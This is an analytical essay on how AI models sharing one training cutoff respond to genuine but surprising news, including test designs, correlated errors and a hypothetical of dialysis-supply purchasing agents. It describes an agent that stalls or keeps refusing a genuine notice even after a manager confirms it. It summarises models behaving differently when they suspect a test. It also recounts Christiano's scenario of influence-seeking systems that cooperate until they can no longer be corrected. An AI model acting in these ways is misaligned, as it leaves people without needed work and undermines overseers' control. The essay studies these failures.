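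The training would need realistic examples, which a developer could get by holding back the most recent text from pretraining. For example, pretraining might use text up to January when the developer has text up to June. In post-training, the developer could then show the model true reports of surprising events from February to June, mixed with invented reports that seem equally unlikely. The developer would reward the model for checking a report, admitting that it can't verify it, or helping while making clear that it is assuming the report is true, and would penalise it for flatly denying a report or accepting it without question. The invented reports are essential because a model trained only on true ones could learn to accept everything.

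Existing experiments give some reason to think this could work. The models that Dhingra and colleagues trained on dated text had more accurate confidence about later periods. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* describes training for roughly the opposite skill of leaving out facts from after a given date. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model revealed the later outcome in 77% of its answers before training and 1% afterwards. In longer encyclopedia-style texts, the share of claims that used later facts fell only from 22% to 14%. Small models can evidently learn a rule about dates, but they apply it less reliably in open-ended tasks. Neither experiment tested how a model responds to startling news.

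Training a model to expect change might also alter only what it writes about itself, as happened with attempts to shift a model's sense of the year. The model could learn to add "my information may be out of date" to every reply and still make plans that depend on a government that no longer exists.

### Telling a model to forget

A developer can't collect reports of next year's crisis, but can instruct a model to answer as if its knowledge ended before a past crisis, which researchers call a prompted cutoff. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* used 1,667 questions to test this on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. An attempt counted as a success if the instruction changed the model's answer to fit the earlier date.

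| Question about | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that changed | Who is the US president, as of 2022? | 82.5% |
| A word that changed meaning | What does "TikTok" mean, as of about 2010? | 70.0% |
| A consequence of a later event | When will the Tokyo Olympics take place, as of 2018? | 19.2% |

The right answer to the last example is 2020, the year planned at the time. A model that answers 2021 is using knowledge of the pandemic, which the question doesn't mention. The researchers suggest two reasons for such leaks. Much pretraining text has no date, so the model may not know which facts to leave out, and its later training may not have included instructions like these.

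Reasoning models did much better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51%. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which used a stricter measure, GPT-4o's success on such questions fell from 50.5% to 25.1% when the prompt told it to think step by step, possibly because the steps brought later facts into the text. This seems to contradict the results for R1 and o3, but those models had been trained to reason at length, while GPT-4o had only been told to. The instruction had almost no effect on gpt-oss-120b, which is also a reasoning model.

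Having GPT-4o restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates raised its score to 66.4%. Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs up to nine years before the event. The model could give the correct year for every event, but it correctly answered "no" only 72% of the time with the basic instruction and 89.5% with both recall steps.

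These percentages depend heavily on the choice of questions. With the same basic prompt and measure, GPT-4o succeeded on 14% of the indirect questions in the first study and 57% in the second. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model in their study answered correctly without a cutoff, which probably explains much of the difference.

Newer models also reveal what happened after a cutoff set in the prompt. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* reports how often three of them gave the real outcome of an event when that cutoff fell shortly before it.

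| Model | Cutoff 1 day before | 14 days before | 30 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 13.1% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 11.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 41.8% | 40.5% |

The figures in the first column probably overstate the leak, because the test counts every correct answer as leaked knowledge and a well-informed person can often predict an outcome the day before. Gemini's rate hardly falls as the time before the outcome increases, which is harder to explain as good forecasting. The instruction "Use only information available before" a date worked better than "Assume today is" that date, and both worked better when placed before the question than after it.

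A prompted cutoff is therefore a weak way to test disbelief, because it can understate or overstate it. A model trained on data about the Maduro raid may accept a report of it because the report matches what it learned. It may also reject the report because the prompt included an instruction to ignore anything after the cutoff, which it would not get in real use.

### Models that have never seen the event

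A model trained only on text up to a fixed date has no knowledge of later events, provided the dates in its training data are right. Historical models such as talkie allow tests across decades, but they differ from current assistants in much more than their cutoff. An ordinary assistant whose cutoff falls before a recent crisis is a better choice. Testers can download older models such as Llama 3.3 and show them real reports from the years since their cutoff. The newest models become usable for these tests as events accumulate after their cutoffs. By December 2026, GPT-6 Astra's stated cutoff was seven months old.

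Older models may respond differently from current ones, so testing them may not show how an unreleased model would respond to a crisis. A developer could find out before a crisis by training a version of the model on text that stops a year earlier and then applying its current post-training, with later material removed. This would be expensive at full size, but a smaller version could show whether a change in post-training makes models more likely to deny true news.

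Invented events aren't a substitute. If a tester makes up a coup and the model calls it fabricated, the model is right.

### A test of both errors

A useful test would pair each of 200 true reports of events after the model's measured cutoff with a false report that is equally unlikely given what the model learned in training. Half the pairs should concern shocks, such as the capture of a leader, and half routine news, such as a company appointment. This would distinguish disbelief of surprising events from a tendency to reject anything new. To match the pairs, testers could compare the probabilities the model gives the two events before it sees any report. Slocum and colleagues found these probabilities more informative than the model's own ratings. Each pair should also match in length, style and apparent source.

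Each model would see every report in a fresh conversation, with today's date in the prompt and a neutral question about what happened. Testers would run the set once without search and once with search results saved from a few hours after the event. They would sort each answer into "true", "false" or "can't tell", counting "fictional" and "simulated" as "false". With equal numbers of true and false reports, one possible score is

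cost = (R + A) / 2 + 0.3 × U

where R is the share of true reports that the model rejects, A is the share of false reports that it accepts, and U is the share of all reports for which it can't tell. Lower is better. The systems in the table are invented.

| System | R | A | U | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies everything | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Accepts everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
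| Never gives a verdict | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.30 |
| Usually right, sometimes unsure | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0.16 |

The penalty of 0.3 for "can't tell" is a choice, but it has to be below 0.5, or guessing would score at least as well as admitting ignorance. If the pairs are well matched, a model without search can't separate true reports from false ones, so the lowest average penalty it can expect is 0.30, by always answering "can't tell". A lower penalty without search would suggest that the false reports contain clues or that the model already knows some of the events. A model with search should do much better.

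Testers should also publish R and A separately, because the right balance between them depends on how the model is used. A news assistant receives many surprising reports that are true, while most of those sent to a rumour-screening system are false. With 200 true reports, a measured rejection rate of 10% would be accurate to within about four percentage points.

Some conversations should also mention the event only in passing, for example in a request for a letter to the Venezuelan government. Testers would check who the letter is addressed to and read any visible reasoning for signs that the model took the news as fiction. A developer could run the whole test before and after adding a notice to the prompt or changing the training, to see whether A rises when R falls.

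## What happens when many deployments share one cutoff?

The results of a test like this would apply to every deployment of the model, because all of them run the same weights. One model may answer questions in a newspaper's chatbot, filter messages at a bank and order supplies for a hospital. Its training data contains nothing about a coup that happens tonight, and if it tends to reject such news in one product, it could do so in the others too. Researchers have measured shared errors on exam questions, numerical estimates and simulated markets, but not on news of a real crisis, so the case for worrying about a shared cutoff rests partly on argument.

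Models from different developers can also have roughly the same cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues found that the last drop in knowledge came between 16 December 2024 and 22 January 2025 for models from Anthropic, xAI, Z.ai and Moonshot. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral's Medium 3.1, it came about half a year earlier. Because of this gap, only some of these models have information about an event in autumn 2024. The gap hardly matters on the first day of a crisis, because the event then falls after every model's cutoff.

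### Five checkers with one blind spot

Companies often guard against a model's mistakes by having other models check its answers. Suppose that five checkers each wrongly reject 10% of true reports. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the same true report is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or once in 100,000 cases. Now suppose that 8 of those 10 percentage points come from a common blind spot, such as a kind of event that all five treat as impossible. Each checker still errs 10% of the time overall, so outside the blind spot its error rate must be about 2.2%. The chance that all five are wrong becomes

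0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022⁵ ≈ 0.08

| | Independent errors | Common blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One given checker is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| At least three of five are wrong | 0.86% | 8.0% |
| All five are wrong | 0.001% | 8.0% |

Testing each checker separately wouldn't reveal the difference, because the first row is the same in both columns. A tester would have to compare whether the checkers fail on the same reports.

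The usual summary of such overlap is the correlation ρ between two checkers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. A group of n checkers then carries about as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

In the blind-spot example ρ is 0.78, so the five checkers count as about 1.2.

### How often models make the same mistakes

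A second copy of a model is a poor check on the first. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to questions about quantities that people can only estimate. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. Averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the errors had been independent and equally likely to fall on either side of the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

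The copies didn't influence each other in this test, but each began with the same mistaken idea of the quantity, so averaging their answers couldn't remove the mistake. Making the copies' word choices more random changed the error by about 1% at most. Three rounds of debate brought the answers much closer together but left the shared error almost unchanged, and the total error ended only about 2% below that of a single copy.

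Different models did somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.591. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies, but no mixture beat the most accurate single model. All 15 models have 72 billion weights or fewer. Errors in the answer key account for some of the overlap, though apparently not much.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models, including larger ones, to judge which of two responses was better and compared the verdicts with trusted answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three developers, were right 92% of the time on average, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

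| Group | Correlation of errors | Effective number | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 copies of one model | 0.91 | 1.1 | Fortuna and Bertalanič |
| 30 answers from different models | 0.59 | 1.7 | Fortuna and Bertalanič |
| Three leading models from three developers | 0.56 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Ten judges made from five small models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 | Hossain and colleagues |

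The effective number measures how independent the models are, not how accurate they are. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the group counted as 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

Earlier models also tended to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. The wrong answers of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an 87% overlap on legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%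 on those questions and the best single model scored 90.5%, although 98.4% of them were answered correctly by at least one of the 15.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives an example that suggests how models come to make the same error. Four models from different families all reported an energy per mole when the reference answer gave it per gram. They had learned the same convention, so their agreement was evidence only that the convention is common.

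A different model can still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts that a Claude model had written. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using two different models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how similar 38 models were by how much space a compression program saved when it stored their texts together. Agreement on wrong answers, corrected for chance, was about half as high among the least similar pairs as among the most similar.

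None of these tests used news from after the models' cutoffs, though HALLMARK, the test with academic references, comes closer. GPT-5.1 rejected nearly all the real papers from 2025, so a second copy would almost always have repeated the first one's mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted most of the recent papers, perhaps partly because of its later cutoff, so checking GPT-5.1's answers with Claude would have helped far more than asking GPT-5.1 again.

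### Shared search services

Search lets each deployment find information its weights lack, but several deployments may rely on the same search service. A failure of Microsoft's search engine Bing in May 2024 also stopped Microsoft's Copilot and the search function in ChatGPT, according to 9to5Mac's *Bing down for many; Copilot, DuckDuckGo, and ChatGPT search too* (2024). Search Engine Land reported that the failure also affected the search engine Ecosia.

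According to Brave (2026), which sells access to its own index of the web, AI products had only three main sources of web search until recently: Brave, Google and Bing. Microsoft closed Bing's public API in August 2025. Huang's *The Startup Powering Perplexity, Meta's AI Search* lists Meta, Perplexity, Mistral and Cohere among Brave's customers. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Using SerpApi To Scrape Google Search Results* (2025) relays a report that ChatGPT answered some questions about current events using results that SerpApi, a small firm, had copied from Google. Perplexity used the same method, and Palazzolo's *Meet the Google-Scraping Startup Used by ChatGPT, Cursor and Perplexity* names the coding assistant Cursor as another user.

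These companies don't all depend on one supplier, though. Peec AI, a firm that analyses AI search, reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT combines OpenAI's own index with at least eight outside providers. At least two of those providers copy Google's results, so they aren't independent of each other. If Google were slow to index the first reports of a crisis, their results would be late too.

A stale search index is a worse problem for a shared system than an outage. An outage is easy to detect because the search returns an error, but a stale index would give every product normal-looking pages from before the event. There is no documented case of this happening across several chatbots in a crisis.

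The pages come from a limited set of sites. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) measured how unevenly ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity spread their citations over websites and found a Gini index of 0.68, where 0 means every site gets the same number of citations and 1 means one site gets them all. In *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026), official, news and specialist sites received 79% to 88% of citations, depending on the platform, and the New York Times, the Guardian and the Wall Street Journal were among the most cited.

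*Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that AI search tools often cite pages far from the top of ordinary search results. Fewer than half the links in Google's AI summaries were among Google's first ten results, and for one OpenAI tool the overlap was close to zero. One bad page is therefore less likely to mislead every system. But citing different pages helps less when many sites repeat a single early report, as they often do with breaking news.

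Routing rules, which determine when a system searches, are harder to compare. Columbia Journalism Review notes that companies don't disclose these rules, and that they probably differ between platforms and change often. But all users of one product share its rules, so if a filter treats a certain kind of startling claim as likely fraud, it may do so for everyone who asks about the same event around the same time.

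### When everyone reads the same wrong report

Similar agents aren't always a problem. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market for a single asset in which language models traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. The price followed the true value more closely when more of the traders were language models. All the models received an accurate signal of that value and pushed the price towards it.

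In a second version, every model also received eight comments each round stating emphatically that the signal was 25% to 30% too high and that traders should use the lower figure. When only language models traded, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. Real news rarely contains such direct instructions, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect.

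Adding more traders doesn't solve this. If each agent's error has variance σ² and the errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error of N agents is

(1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. In a separate test by Ross and colleagues, averaging could reduce the variance from 0.021 to no less than 0.010, however many models were included. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes the same argument about companies whose agents all run one model, where a fault reaches every agent at once. The author chose the paper's numbers as illustrations, so they show how such a failure could work but not how likely it is.

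### A shared gap with different results

On 3 January 2026, WIRED tested four chatbots on the capture of Nicolás Maduro, which was not in any of their training data. Two reported the capture and two denied it. All four had the same gap in knowledge, so the difference must have come from search, routing, the system prompt, the model's training or chance. This is the best direct evidence that a shared cutoff does not by itself lead to shared behaviour.

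Asking each of the four chatbots one question can't show how they would differ on average. The four also ran different models, and a thousand copies of one model with the same prompt could be much more alike. But copies of a single product don't always agree, as ChatGPT's conflicting answers about Joe Biden's withdrawal showed.

How much the deployments agree therefore depends on how much they share besides the cutoff. Copies of the same model with the same instructions and the same search tool, or no search tool, are the most likely to fail together.

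### A hypothetical case: the purchasing agents

In a hypothetical case, a thousand firms run dialysis clinics, and each uses an agent, a language model that can act through software, to buy supplies. The agents all run the same model with the same instructions to watch for fraud, and none can search the web. One morning a cyberattack shuts every large port in the country, which has never happened before. A supplier of dialysis fluid emails its customers that the usual delivery route has closed and stock is short. Each clinic must confirm a new collection point by 4 pm to keep its share.

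The notice is genuine, but it looks like a scam because it is urgent, includes a request to change delivery details, and reports an event that contradicts the model's training data on ports.

| Step | Does it need a false belief? | What authority does it need? | Where could a person notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent labels the notice as fraud | Yes | Access to email | In a list of blocked messages |
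| It doesn't confirm the collection point | No, doubt is enough | Handling notices without review | When the supplier phones |
| It blocks the supplier's address | Yes | Changing supplier records | When staff look for later messages |
| It reports the supplier to a fraud list that other firms use | Yes | Writing to the shared list | At the list's operator, which gets hundreds of reports about a well-known firm |
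| It orders more fluid through a closed port | Yes | Spending money | When the delivery doesn't arrive |
| The supplier gives the unclaimed stock to others | No | None for the agent | At the supplier, which gets almost no replies |

The second row is the most troubling because the agent fails without making a factual error. It replies "I can't verify this" and waits, which would be a good answer in a chatbot. Here it misses the deadline, just as an agent that is certain the notice is fake would. The clinic needs an uncertain agent to quickly message a person who can phone the supplier.

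The earlier arithmetic shows why, with a thousand such agents, it matters whether they make the same errors. Suppose each agent wrongly rejects 10% of genuine notices. If their errors are independent, the supplier gets about 900 confirmations for every notice and can phone the other hundred clinics. If a shared blind spot causes 8 of those 10 percentage points, the supplier gets about 978 confirmations for most notices and none for the other 8%. The average is 900 in both cases, so months of ordinary service could look the same or even better with the blind spot.

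A failure on this scale is also easier to notice. If each clinic has just a 1% chance of spotting the mistake in the first hour, and the clinics are independent, the chance that at least one of them spots it is

1 − 0.99^1,000 ≈ 99.996%

But one clinic's discovery helps the others only if someone tells them. The supplier is in a better position, because it can see that nearly all its customers have stopped replying. On the day of a national cyberattack, it may also have no working phones, and its staff may assume the attack caused the silence.

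Agents could still cause trouble by all doing the same thing, even if they believe the notice. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that language models made more similar choices than people did in simple games and were much worse at deliberately choosing differently from one another. If a thousand agents look for a second supplier, many may pick the same one and exhaust its stock.

### What agents say and what they do

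The example assumes that an agent which distrusts a notice won't act on it. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 196 false notices about payments, passwords, schedules and procedures. Each had a genuine counterpart from the same fictional organisation. Five models rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7, then received a user's request to act on it, along with simulated tools for payments, messages and calendar changes. The table counts a rating of 3 or less as distrust. The last column shows how often the models handled genuine notices correctly after a short warning about misinformation.

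| Model | Acted on false notices it distrusted | Handled genuine notices, no warning | Handled genuine notices, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 67% | 99% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27% | 89% | 48% |

The models' stated beliefs were a weak guide to their actions. Gemini refused every false request for a password or payment, but it acted on 48% of the false notices about schedules and procedures, even though it rated their credibility at only 1.7 on average. The type of request apparently mattered more than whether the model believed the notice. Asking the models for a rating also reduced how often they acted on false notices, by 15 percentage points.

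If a clinic employee tells the agent to confirm the collection point, it may well do so even though it classifies the notice as a scam. The hypothetical agents, however, read their email without a specific request. In one variation, Kanaan and colleagues had the user forward a notice and ask the model to handle it appropriately. Harmful actions fell to 54% of their earlier level, and correct handling of genuine notices fell by a similar proportion. An agent with a vague instruction is therefore more likely to take no action on a genuine notice.

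The warning result is the most relevant to a shared failure. The warning reduced Gemini's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but the model then failed to act on more than half of the genuine notices. A software vendor that added such a sentence to one prompt would change the behaviour of every customer's agent at the same time. The study ran each case once, so it can't show whether copies of Gemini would neglect the same notices. Its genuine notices were about routine matters, and four of the five models are small. Models might neglect an emergency notice more often, since it gives them more reason for doubt.

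### Acting while suspecting a test

Some models, including Gemini 3, have mistaken real news for an invented scenario. An agent that thinks it is in a test might take less care because it assumes no real clinic will run out of fluid, or more care because it assumes someone is watching. Studies of whether this belief changes behavior have found both little effect and a real one.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activations so that it voiced less suspicion of being tested. The model then misbehaved more in some scenarios designed to tempt it, which suggests that suspicion had been improving its conduct. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether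 or not they wrote about being tested. Kaplan also trained two small models on harmful advice and found that the questions that most resembled a test revealed the damage to their behaviour as well as the other questions did.

A model's written answers may also be a poor measure of its suspicion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activations of six open models distinguish test questions from ordinary conversations. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign of suspicion, and the activations barely predicted which answers would show it.

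These studies mostly examine whether a model behaves better in a test than in real use. A crisis would raise the opposite problem, in which the model mistakes a real situation for a test. That mistake might do little harm, or even help, if suspicion makes models more careful, but it could do a lot of harm if the model believes the clinics are fictional and picks an answer to please an examiner. No published experiment separates these cases.

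### Christiano's argument

In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, written before today's chatbots, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how automated systems could fail together in a crisis. His argument, which concerns the systems' goals as well as their knowledge, is roughly as follows.

Training tries out many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. Some of these might aim at gaining influence, and they would score well too, because systems that perform well are given more responsibility. These systems do best by being useful while people can still correct or replace them. People fix the small failures they see and hand over more work, until society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed at once. The influence-seeking systems then stop cooperating because they no longer gain from it.

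Christiano expects the breakdown to happen during a war between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, the shock causes a few systems to fail. Their failures make the disturbance larger and push other systems further from the conditions they trained in, so those systems fail too. Frightened people also make mistakes. Afterwards, the influence-seeking systems are still there and too capable to remove.

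The cascade and the influence-seeking are separate parts of the argument. Agents whose only fault is outdated beliefs, such as the purchasing agents, could start a cascade, but nothing about them would prevent people from repairing the damage the next day. The permanent loss of control depends on the systems' aims. A shared cutoff strengthens the case for a cascade because it gives many systems the same gap at the same moment, but it is not evidence that those systems seek influence.

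Christiano wrote that he didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking, though he thought it very plausible that it would happen by default. He thought one reason for reassurance was that training changes systems gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to seek influence. He also conceded that any precise story of catastrophe is very unlikely to be true in its details. A commenter on the essay worried that one vivid story would make readers forget the other ways AI could go wrong.

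### Outdated facts and bad aims

Unfamiliar conditions can also reveal that a system learned the wrong aim, even if the system has no plan to gain influence. In goal misgeneralization, a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues an aim its designers did not intend. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the standard example, the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it ran to the end and ignored the coin. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" had earned the same reward throughout training, so training had not taught the agent which one its designers meant.

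Another agent trained in a game with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good idea. In a version with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes the general problem that two goals can lead to identical behaviour in training and different behaviour outside it, so no one can tell which goal a system has by observing its training. Researchers are now trying to predict the outcome from how a system was trained. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined agents from more than 100 training procedures, each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. The agents learned by trial and error, and it isn't clear how far the results apply to language models.

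A purchasing agent could fail in either way. One agent aims to keep the clinic supplied and avoid fraud, but relies on outdated information that the ports are open. Another has learned to avoid anything resembling fraud, because in ordinary months this earned the same approval as buying sensibly. On the first day of the crisis, both reject the notice, so their records look the same.

You can tell them apart by supplying the missing fact. Suppose a manager confirms through a trusted channel that the ports have closed and the notice is real. The first agent now confirms the collection point. The second agrees that the notice is genuine but still won't act, or finds another reason to delay, so updating its knowledge wouldn't help.

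The distinction isn't always this clear. A model may have learned to treat whatever contradicts its stored knowledge as a mistake, which is neither an outdated fact nor exactly an aim. A single refusal after confirmation could also reflect doubt about the manager's message, so a tester would need to vary the strength of the confirmation and see whether the agent's behaviour changes with it.

The evidence on outdated knowledge, from pandemic tweets to the denials of Maduro's capture, mainly concerns agents of the first kind. Gemini 3 accepted the year once it could search, and ChatGPT reported the capture correctly two days after denying it. A model can make either error without having a bad aim, and both models improved when they had better information. This evidence doesn't show that current assistants have sound aims, because in almost all of these tests the model only had to answer a question.

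### How much to worry

The best reason for concern is that two ordinary safeguards weaken at the same time. Asking another copy of the model adds almost no new information, and the people who would normally catch a mistake are busy with the crisis. Better models don't clearly help, since the more accurate models in several of these studies shared more of their errors. As models improve, firms also have more reason to remove human approval from routine decisions, but years of good performance in quiet times are weak evidence of how agents will perform when they all meet the same unfamiliar event.

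The best reason to doubt that a shared cutoff would make many deployments fail together is that nobody has documented a crisis in which it did. The only direct comparison, on the morning of Maduro's capture, produced opposite answers. For serious harm, the agents must reject the same true report, have the authority to act on that judgement and go uncorrected until it is too late. Each condition is plausible by itself, but firms differ in their prompts, search tools and approval rules, so their agents may not all meet them. A developer that hears of the mistake can also correct many copies within minutes with one notice, although the notice may not reach products that other companies have built.

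The risk is therefore greatest where deployments differ least, such as in an industry where most firms buy the same agent from one vendor and keep its default settings. A vendor could measure the risk before a crisis by giving a hundred copies the same genuine but startling notice and counting how many neither respond nor tell a person.
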